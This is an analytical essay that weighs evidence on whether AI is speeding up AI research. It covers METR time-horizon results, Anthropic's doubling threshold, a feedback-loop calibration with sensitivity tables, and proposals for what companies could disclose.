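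METR put Mythos Preview's time horizon at "at least" 16 hours, but its test cannot distinguish 16 hours from the roughly 40 that Todd inferred from the AECI. Claude Opus 4.6, released about two months earlier, had a horizon of 12 hours. If Mythos Preview's horizon was 16 hours, the increase was 0.4 doublings, slightly less than expected in two months. If it was about 40 hours, the increase was 1.7 doublings, about 3.5 times the usual pace.

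Horizons at an 80 percent success rate are shorter and can still be measured. Todd called this a crucial number to watch, and expected about six hours for Mythos Preview if it really was far ahead of trend. METR estimated three hours, up from about one hour for Opus 4.6. That is 1.6 doublings, or about six months of progress at the post-2024 pace. The result was above trend but short of the six hours. It also covers only one model, and the estimates have wide margins of error.

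*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that publicly available models were still improving quickly at skills relevant to AI R&D and had become harder to measure.

Naam prefers evidence from real work, so he uses OpenAI's chart of how often its agents succeed at researchers' tasks. Even on tasks of less than 15 minutes, agents succeeded without human intervention only 86 percent of the time. From the chart, Naam estimates that the 80 percent horizon, the task length at which agents succeed 80 percent of the time, is roughly 15 minutes. He finds that July's results were no better than the average for the first seven months of the year. Using the five-point rule, he would have expected a horizon of about four hours for GPT‑5.6 Sol, 16 times as long.

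The gap in level is less informative than it looks, because METR's tasks are cleaner than a researcher's requests, as Naam acknowledges. A researcher may also step in after changing their mind, even if the agent has done nothing wrong. The flat trend is more interesting because it counts against a rapid acceleration in useful research ability over those months, when internal agent use was rising rapidly.

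The tasks changed, however. OpenAI reports that its researchers increasingly delegated higher-level work, so a 15-minute task in July may have been harder than one in January. Success rates that include human help generally rose, so agents could have improved a good deal even though the unaided horizon did not change. In November, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* updated the comparison with data up to October. The horizon had grown since June, but far more slowly than the AI 2027 forecast or an extrapolation of METR's chart implied.

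### Anthropic's doubling test

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models, includes this check as a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Ajeya Cotra of METR sets out the threshold's two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to its research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating that research rather than from more compute or other inputs.

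Anthropic's system cards track the pace of AI progress by comparing the recent slope of the AECI with its earlier slope. As of September 2026, Anthropic had not found that the pace had doubled. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in a card for a smaller Haiku model.

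METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, soon superseded that finding. METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The assessment was based on 11 weeks of work with internal data and about 15 interviews. Three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October, contributed to this result (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). With public models alone, thezvi notes, one could still describe the record as a single step up at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace.

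METR's overall judgement, which covers only well-specified tasks, was that the pace of AI progress had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and that including other laboratories' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Quoting only the 1.9 estimate therefore leaves out most of the uncertainty.

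METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It is much less sure how much AI contributed, but guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If progress has doubled, that would mean AI alone raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. This answers part of nostalgebraist's objection, because training on reasoning could have started the acceleration and AI could be keeping it up. But outsiders can't examine the argument, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including METR's reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI.

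Anthropic told prospective shareholders that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had crossed its early-warning threshold, but agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. METR also concluded that the public version of the August report "overall understates" the acceleration under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR (2026) had already objected in May that Anthropic's February report relied on a staff survey too small and too coarse to reveal much about the risk.

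Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the research. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

Cotra's arithmetic allows a rough check on the attribution. Training compute drives only part of AI progress, and its growth has not sped up, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, research output rises with the square root of labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up, Cotra calculates that researchers would need to be roughly 4 to 9 times as productive. She then raises this to about 10 because faster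 progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Anthropic staff report about a 12-fold uplift from their best internal model. But the best guess for the spring, after correcting for known biases, is an uplift of 1.5 to 2, which by the same arithmetic would speed up overall progress by only about 10 to 30 percent. Todd got a similar figure, 20 percent, from an uplift of 1.6. So either uplift grew roughly fivefold or more within about six months, or AI explains less of the doubling than METR believes. I find this the hardest part of METR's conclusion to accept without seeing the redacted evidence. A large rise is possible, since the internal models are much newer than those in most uplift studies, but no outside measurement has confirmed one.

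### What else could speed up progress

Todd found two explanations for Mythos Preview most plausible. One was chance, helped by Anthropic's having lagged before, and the other was more training compute. The model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that it was about five times larger. A single large increase in compute produces a jump, after which scores should return to their old slope. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a commenter found that a jump at Mythos fits METR's data quite well if the slope afterwards is also 1.63 times as steep. That would still be a real acceleration, though a smaller one than METR's headline figure. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing the training compute of each model, which would help separate gains from larger training runs from gains due to better algorithms, which raise the score at a given amount of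 compute.

Reinforcement learning on reasoning is harder to rule out. The commenter popst argues that laboratories are scaling up expensive methods from very low starting points, which would give a temporary acceleration. If reinforcement learning takes 2 of every 100 units of training compute, a company can increase it tenfold and raise the total only to 118. If it takes 50 units, the same increase raises the total to 550. Progress from this source can therefore be very fast at first, but then has to slow towards the growth rate of total compute.

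A company's total training compute could therefore keep growing steadily while a change in how it was used sped up progress. METR had separate data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, so it could check for this. Others can watch how fast AI improves once reinforcement learning takes a large and stable share of training compute. If progress slows again, the shift towards reinforcement learning probably caused the acceleration. If the pace holds or rises while staff and compute grow no faster than before, AI's help with research becomes the more likely cause.

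More staff and better data can also raise the pace. A surge in hiring should speed up progress some months later, and the effect should fade once hiring slows. Newly bought data should help most in the subjects it covers. A general improvement in training methods, whoever found it, would show up across many subjects at once. METR saw Anthropic's headcount figures, but the public cannot yet compare them with how fast Anthropic's models have improved.

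Revenue pays for all of these inputs, and its growth has sped up. By Todd's figures, the revenue of frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. He adds that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so growth in the total speeds up as Anthropic's share of it rises. If two companies had revenues of 9 and 1, growing 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, their combined revenue would grow 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate had changed.

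An industry's best score can speed up in the same way. If a faster-improving company overtakes a slower one, the best score starts rising faster even though neither company has sped up. Analysts should therefore check any future acceleration in the ECI company by company before attributing it to a feedback loop.

Rising revenue also makes it useful to compare progress with its cost. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* recounts work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. We would expect this pattern if the acceleration came from higher spending. No frontier company has yet stopped increasing its spending, so nobody has seen whether progress would keep accelerating if spending stopped growing.

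### Reasons an effect might stay hidden

People who believe in a strong loop can reply that public scores lag behind progress inside AI companies. The best models may spend months inside a company before anyone else can test them, and the generation time adds a further delay before a model's help with research reaches its successor. Agents that OpenAI's researchers used heavily in June 2026 may have contributed little to GPT-6 Astra in September and much more to models due in 2027. The steady ECI record up to September is therefore weak evidence against a loop that started in the summer.

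Internal scores avoid the delay before release, and METR's use of them is a real advance, but anyone repeating the check should date every model by the same event. Suppose scores rise steadily by 15 points a year, and a chart places old models at their release dates but the newest one at the end of its training, three months before it would be released. A year's gain then appears to take nine months, and the slope looks like 20 points a year.

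Saturated tests can also hide an acceleration, as METR's 16-hour limit shows. Harder tasks would help, but only the newest models may be able to do any of them, which makes it hard to measure the earlier rate of progress on the same scale.

The training pauses of 2026 explain much less. A company that normally gains 15 points a year loses about 0.6 points if it makes no progress for two weeks, the length of OpenAI's summer pause in reinforcement learning. The disruption lasted longer than the pause, and most of the chips allotted to Astra-class experiments between 20 July and 6 August went to runs that tested safety and security measures. Even so, the company would lose only 2.5 points if it made no progress for two months. A loss of that size could hide a change in one quarter's results, but it would not cancel out a doubling in the pace of progress that lasted a year.

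The most interesting reply is that ideas are getting harder to find, so progress might have slowed without AI. Researchers with agents may be working several times as effectively just to keep up the old pace. Cotra makes the related point that for Anthropic to sustain a faster pace without faster growth in compute, its effective labour must grow faster than before, so the uplift from AI must keep rising.

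This could well be true, and it would mean that progress is faster than it would be without AI's help. But it would not support the claim that progress is compounding. If better agents, together with more chips and staff every year, add only enough effort to keep progress at the same pace, the feedback loop is too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself. A steady ECI slope is therefore good evidence against self-sustaining acceleration over the period it covers, but very poor evidence about whether agents are useful.

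### How long a doubling takes to show

At 15 points a year, the best score rises 3.75 points in three months. If the pace doubles, it rises 7.5 points, only 3.75 more than on the old trend, and models scatter around any trend by a few points. On dprkay's reading, the models in each of two pairs on METR's chart differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points just because they are earlier and later versions of the same underlying model.

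The table shows how slowly the evidence builds up. It assumes one new model every two months, a typical scatter of 2 points around the trend, and an old pace of exactly 15 points a year. The typical error is the standard error of the newly fitted slope. As a rough rule, a change is worth taking seriously only if it is at least twice the typical error.

| Time covered | Models | Typical error in the new slope, points a year | Size of a doubling (15 extra points a year) | Size of a 20 percent speed-up (3 extra points a year) |
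|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 | 8.5 | 1.8 times the error | 0.4 times |
| 6 months | 4 | 5.4 | 2.8 times | 0.6 times |
| 12 months | 7 | 2.3 | 6.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 24 months | 13 | 0.9 | 17 times | 3.4 times |

A doubling in the pace of progress should become visible in about half a year, whereas the 20 percent speed-up that Todd inferred would take well over a year. Both figures are optimistic. They apply only if the date of the change is known in advance, but analysts usually pick it after seeing the scores, which makes chance bends in the trend look more convincing. They also don't account for disagreement over which tests to include, and that choice alone changed METR's estimate substantially.

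By this standard, the public ECI record is long enough to make it unlikely that the industry's pace doubled at the start of 2026 and stayed there, but not long enough to rule out a 20 percent speed-up or a larger one that began in the summer. Anthropic's internal record covers a full year, so chance is unlikely to explain all of its change in slope. Most of the remaining doubt about that record is about the choice of method and the cause.

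Telling a single doubling from the start of a compounding process takes even longer. Suppose a company's pace has already doubled from 15 to 30 points a year. In one case it stays at 30, and in the other it climbs steadily to 60 over the next 12 months. The total gains in the two cases differ by less than 1 point after three months, less than 4 after six months, and 15 after a year. For models that began to pull away in late 2026, the 15-point gap would appear in late 2027.

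## Putting numbers into the condition

It could take until late 2027 to tell from the trend in capability whether progress is compounding. Estimating the strength of the loop directly is quicker but much less certain. Cunningham and colleagues made a first attempt in September 2026. The loop's strength is the product of three terms, and they found usable numbers for two of them, the return to research and the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. They then calculated how large the third, the response of research effort to capability, would have to be for the loop to compound.

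They set the return to research at 1 (ln 3 / ln 3) because they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both tripled each year.

They use about 6.5 for the response of capability to efficiency. They define capability as the exponential of the ECI, so each extra point multiplies capability by the same factor. In Epoch AI's data, one percent more training compute goes with about 0.065 more ECI points, and they assume one percent more efficiency adds the same amount. Doubling either compute or efficiency therefore adds about 4.5 points.

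These two terms multiply to 6.5, so the loop compounds if one more ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so on these numbers Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive. Over a longer stretch, research effort has to double every time the ECI rises by 4.5 points.

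To see whether it does, Cunningham and colleagues look at the 16-point gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Opus 4.8. They assume AI gave researchers no clear uplift at the start, and for the end they use the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported, though they consider this figure very likely too high. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is ln 4 / 16, or about 9 percent a point. That is below the threshold and gives a loop strength of about 0.56.

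In their note for METR, two of these economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They think its most uncertain part is the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress.

### How far the answer moves

The table changes one or two assumptions at a time. Cunningham and colleagues published the thresholds and the 9 percent behind the first row. The loop strengths and all the other rows come from simple arithmetic with their formula, and they have not published those results.

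| Assumption | Effort needed per ECI point | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift of 4 over 16 points | 15% | 0.56 |
| Uplift of 1.5 | 15% | 0.16 |
| Uplift of 2 | 15% | 0.28 |
| Uplift of 8 | 15% | 0.84 |
| Uplift of 12 | 15% | 1.01 |
| Uplift of 4, acting only on labour, which is a third of spending | 15% | 0.19 |
| Uplift of 4, with efficiency growing tenfold a year | 7% | 1.18 |
| Uplift of 4, with both of these changes | 7% | 0.39 |
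| Uplift rising from 1.5 to 4 over the last 6 points | 15% | 1.06 |

Loop strength depends on the logarithm of uplift, so doubling the uplift from 4 to 8 increases loop strength by only 50%. For the same reason, exaggeration in the surveys distorts the result less than one might expect. Cutting the claimed uplift from 4 to 2 halves the loop strength, and so does cutting it from 16 to 4.

The fourfold uplift and the 16 points refer to different models. Anthropic's staff were describing Claude Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points are the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview were only 12 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the loop strength would be 0.75, and at 20 points it would be 0.45. The mismatch cannot by itself raise the estimate above 1.

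How labour is treated matters more. A researcher who gets four times as much done still has the same chips for experiments. If labour accounts for a third of research spending, as in the older estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, a fourfold uplift multiplies total effort by only about 1.59 (the cube root of 4), and the loop strength falls to 0.19. Reaching 1 over the same 16 points would then take an uplift of about 1,600-fold rather than 12-fold, far more than any survey reports. If labour accounts for half, as in Cotra's arithmetic, the loop strength is 0.28.

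This correction is probably in the right direction, and Cunningham and colleagues note that research output rises by less than researchers' uplift. The size of the correction is much less certain, because AI can also make experiments more valuable, by choosing better ones or wasting fewer chips, and an uplift that acts only on labour leaves this out.

### How fast algorithms improve

The estimate crosses 1 most easily if algorithms have been improving faster than threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of that rate. The last two columns below show the results of applying their method to each, with research effort still tripling every year and a fourfold uplift over 16 points.

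| Estimate | Covers | Growth per year | Return to research | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | Pretraining | 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier models | Pretraining | 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3-fold | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | All of training | 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 0.64 |
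| Anson Ho, 2026 | All of training | 10-fold | 2.10 | 1.18 |

The last two rows are preferable because dividing pretraining progress alone by the growth of all research effort understates the return. Some of that effort goes into post-training.

But tenfold annual growth in efficiency is hard to reconcile with the other numbers. If each 2.7-fold rise in efficiency adds 6.5 ECI points, tenfold growth would add about 15 points a year. That would account for all of the recent rise in the best ECI score, yet training compute, which has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, should have added another 9 or 10 points. Threefold growth in efficiency would add about 7 points, which together with compute makes 16 to 18 a year. This is close to the observed pace since 2024, but about twice the pace before it.

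Someone who believes in tenfold growth can reply that 6.5 is too high. If efficiency grew tenfold and training compute 4.5-fold, an ECI rise of 15 points a year would imply a response of about 4. The loop strength would then fall from 1.18 to about 0.72, which is above the published calibration but still below 1. Training compute may also have grown more slowly since 2024, when companies stopped disclosing enough for good estimates. In that case the tenfold figure could be right.

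The growth of research effort is less uncertain. If staff doubled and chips grew 3.3-fold each year, and labour was a third of spending, effort grew about 2.8-fold a year. That would raise the return only from 1 to 1.07.

### An average hides the latest step

All the estimates above, except the one in the last row of the first table, spread the gain evenly over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think this is wrong because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The loop depends on the effect of the latest point.

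Suppose uplift rose from 1 to 1.5 over the first 10 points and from 1.5 to 4 over the last 6. The average gain is still 9 percent a point, but it was about 4 percent a point early on and 16 percent later, so the loop strength rose from about 0.26 to 1.06. The loop would now be compounding, although a calculation using the average would indicate that it wasn't. If uplift acts only on labour and labour is a third of spending, the later loop strength falls to 0.35.

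This is the best argument against taking much comfort from the 0.56 figure, and there is now some evidence to test it on. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's staff report a 12-fold uplift from their best internal model, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

The calibration also requires an uplift of 12 for a gap of 16 points, but the newest internal model is presumably further ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet than Opus 4.8 was. The required uplift rises to about 22 at 20 points and about 47 at 25 points, so an uplift of 12 does not show that the loop has crossed the threshold.

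The doubling from Mythos 5 is more informative. If it applied to all research effort, the loop would compound as long as the newest model was less than 4.5 points better than Mythos 5, but outsiders don't know the gap. At 15 points a year, a 4.5-point gain takes 3.6 months. If Anthropic's models really are improving twice as fast, it takes less than two, so a doubling of uplift over "a few months" may be too slow for the loop to compound. If only labour benefits, and labour is a third of spending, the newest model would have to be less than 1.5 points better.

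METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Staff answered informal Slack polls with little thought, and an individual's gain is not the same as the whole company's. The polls are a reason to measure the latest step properly, but they are too weak to establish that it was large enough.

### Why the compute and token figures do not fit

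The calibration has no separate term for OpenAI's 100-fold rise in the share of research compute used for coding inference. Counting that rise as growth in research effort would make the loop look weaker, but the result would be meaningless because the efficiency estimate predates coding agents and does not include anything they discovered. Suppose inference averaged 2.5 percent of research spending and grew 100-fold in six months while other inputs kept tripling each year. Research effort would then grow 3.7-fold a year, and dividing the old growth in efficiency by this new growth in effort would lower the return from 1 to about 0.84.

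The level of spending does matter, because Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strongly research effort responds to capability as γ × S. Here S is agents' share of research spending, and γ (gamma) reflects how many copies of the old model a better one is worth. Estimates from 2023 put γ between 0.15 and 0.3, so improving a model by one ECI point is worth as much as having 16 to 35 percent more copies of the old one.

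At those values, the loop looks weak. If a company spends 5 percent of its research budget on agents, the loop's strength is between 0.05 and 0.1, and at 20 percent it is between 0.2 and 0.4. Even at the upper value of γ, the company would have to spend about half its research budget on agents for the strength to reach 1.

But the estimates of γ are old and combine two studies that used different tasks and generations of models. They also look low for research. At 0.3, a model 16 points better is worth about 120 copies of the old one, yet 120 copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably could not find a bug that only a much better model could understand. If γ were 1, each additional point would multiply the number of copies a model is worth by 2.7, and agents would need only about 15 percent of research spending for the loop to compound.

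A 100-fold rise that ends at 1 percent of spending therefore gives one-twentieth the loop strength of one that ends at 20 percent. The size of the rise alone doesn't determine loop strength, and the same is true of the 22-fold rise in tokens.

### Loops that the calibration leaves out

The calibration covers only the loop through training methods. Better models also find ways to run models with less compute, which gives a company more agent work from the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this second loop in an appendix, where its strength is added to that of the main loop. If the main loop's strength were 0.56, the total would reach 1 if more efficient inference contributed another 0.44. They think this contribution is currently weak, because agents in METR's speedrun test found little further improvement once spending reached a few thousand dollars per run.

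Better models also earn money that pays for more chips, which would add to the total. So would improvements that spread between companies. Suppose two companies each have a loop strength of 0.6 from their own discoveries, and each gets another 0.5 from the other's. Neither would accelerate alone, but together they have a loop strength of 1.1. Ideas spread through published papers, departing staff and imitation, though secrecy presumably weakens this spread.

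Accounting for other omissions would lower the estimate. The figure of 6.5 assumes that better algorithms help as much as more training compute, whatever the size of the model. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme counterexample in which capability equals training compute multiplied by efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. Once efficiency exceeds training compute, better algorithms add nothing and the loop stops until the company buys more chips.

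They also give a reason to doubt that this would happen. Companies have been buying more chips every year, so they have had much more reason to look for methods that work best at large scale than for ones that make better use of a fixed number of chips. If chips ran short, researchers could look for methods that make better use of the chips they had. Academic laboratories, which have few chips, already do this to some extent.

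METR looked for such limits inside Anthropic and saw no evidence that algorithms, compute for training or experiments, or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. thezvi quotes METR's warning that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. METR's finding is modest evidence that the elasticities will not fall sharply within a year, but it does not show what they are now.

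### How other estimates compare

Naam thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to compound, which implies a present strength of 0.1 to 0.2. The formula gives the same range for an uplift of 1.5, or for a fourfold uplift that acts only on labour, so his pessimism doesn't depend on unusual assumptions. But the formula gives a strength above 1 if most of the uplift arrived recently, so it does not prove him right.

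The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, tracks uplift over time in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. It subtracts 1 from uplift to isolate what AI adds, and asks how long that amount takes to double. In the group's full model, the doubling time shortens as AI takes over more coding tasks, although growth stays roughly exponential until coding is close to full automation. The group uses uplift to estimate how much more AI must improve before it can automate coding.

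Respondents to METR's survey of technical workers estimated that the part added by AI rose from 0.3 in March 2025 to 1 a year later, which gives a doubling time of about seven months by this method. Their forecast for March 2027 implies a longer doubling time of about 20 months.

For the loop to compound at 15 ECI points a year, research effort must double every 3.6 months. The part added by AI must double at least that fast, since raising the uplift from 2 to 3 doubles that part, from 1 to 2, but increases total effort by only half. A doubling time of seven months is too long, even if the uplift applies to all of research. These respondents worked at many kinds of organisations, so frontier laboratories may well be doing better.

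Forecasters were more cautious before agents became widespread. Cunningham and colleagues report that in a METR pilot study in August 2025, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would grow three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8 percent. If training compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year, algorithms would have to improve nearly six times as fast as before for growth in effective compute to triple. This acceleration does not require a loop strength above 1, because a strength of 0.83 would eventually produce it if outside inputs kept growing steadily.

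METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has doubled is ambiguous for the same reason. By Cotra's arithmetic, algorithms there must be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. A loop with a strength of 0.6 to 0.67 would eventually reach that rate, but a stronger loop would also pass through it while still speeding up.

The doubling has still changed some forecasts a great deal. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo had put the chance of benchmark trends accelerating as they did at only about 4 percent. METR's findings were the largest single influence on the group's new forecasts. thezvi also expects very fast progress but gives less than even odds of such a researcher in 2027, and worries that some people are overreacting.

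Forecasters can reasonably change their minds a lot when something they thought very unlikely happens, but much of this change depends on METR's guess that AI causes about 80 percent of the acceleration. Infobae reports that METR also acknowledges that its index covers easily checked tasks, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either problem would make the loop look stronger than it is. These forecasts are also about when AI will be able to take over research, which could happen whether the loop strength is above or below 1.

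### What companies could disclose

The range from about 0.05 to more than 1 is too wide to be very useful, and most of the uncertainty is about facts that the companies already know. Knowing what shares of spending go to staff, experimental compute and inference for agents would help most. Those shares would show how much of an uplift counts towards research effort, and would allow the compute figures to be used as a term in the condition. Cunningham and colleagues ask for these shares over time, along with staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers. They also ask for total research spending and a matching price index, because chips get cheaper quickly while salaries do not.

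Knowing the training compute for each model since 2024 would narrow the estimates of algorithmic progress, which currently range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. Measuring efficiency at several model sizes would show whether new methods help only the largest runs.

Thezvi's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI released its base models' perplexity over time and proposed the measure as a way to pace the frontier. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Thezvi's *AI #196* adds that OpenAI called on other companies to publish theirs. Combined with training compute, these scores would help measure progress in pretraining. Without the compute figures, nobody can separate better algorithms from bigger training runs. Perplexity also leaves out most of what reinforcement learning adds.

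Measuring how research effort responds to capability requires an experiment. The Decoder reports that METR considers a controlled comparison of the same researchers with and without AI extremely informative but hard to organise. Comparing two models would be better for studying the loop, since the question is how much the latest improvement added. Cunningham and colleagues ask for a randomised trial of the benefits of extra capability. Recruiting for a two-model comparison would also be easier, because nobody would have to work without AI.

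The two models should be several ECI points apart, because a 15 percent effect from a single point would be easy to miss. Over 4.5 points, the average rate of 9 percent a point predicts about 48 percent more research effort, while the threshold is a 100 percent increase. A trial of moderate size could probably distinguish the two. If the trial measured only researchers' own output, and labour was a third of effort, the threshold would be an eightfold gain in that output.

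Companies could also report how many of the improvements in each new model came from AI, and how long an improvement takes to reach the next model. A laboratory has a weak loop if its agents find many improvements that never reach the next model. The time per cycle would show how quickly even a strong loop could act.

The main objection to disclosure is that it could help competitors. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the redactions in METR's assessment partly by arguing that details of what drives the speed-up might give others "a roadmap", as quoted by ETV Bharat. That is a good reason to withhold methods, but a much weaker reason to withhold the share of spending on agents, from which a rival could learn little about how to train a model.

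Anthropic has already shown METR its headcount, training compute, historical algorithmic efficiency and agents' inference spending, according to thezvi. Those are most of the terms in the condition. If Anthropic agreed, METR could calculate a loop strength from them and publish only the result with its uncertainty.

The weakness of voluntary disclosure is that companies choose what to show. OpenAI thinks the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. In November the AI Futures Project proposed verified disclosures of how companies allocate compute, as a first step towards pacing frontier AI development. Verification would matter because a company can reclassify a coding agent's bill from "research" to "product" without changing what its researchers do.

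### A checklist for the next figure

1. Find out whether the number counts an input, researchers' output or AI progress itself.
2. Look for the starting level and the share of research spending.
3. Check whether the number compares the newest model with the one before it or with no AI at all.
4. Find the difference in ECI between the two models. Research effort has to double for every 4.5 points, or for every 2 points or so if algorithms have been improving tenfold a year.
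5. Ask whether the gain applies to all of research or only to people's work. If it is only to people's work, and labour is a third of effort, doubling effort takes an eightfold gain.
6. Subtract what extra chips and staff would have achieved anyway.
7. See whether anyone outside the company checked the number, and whether the company has published the same measure before. A repeated measure that has stopped rising is more informative than a new one that has just soared.
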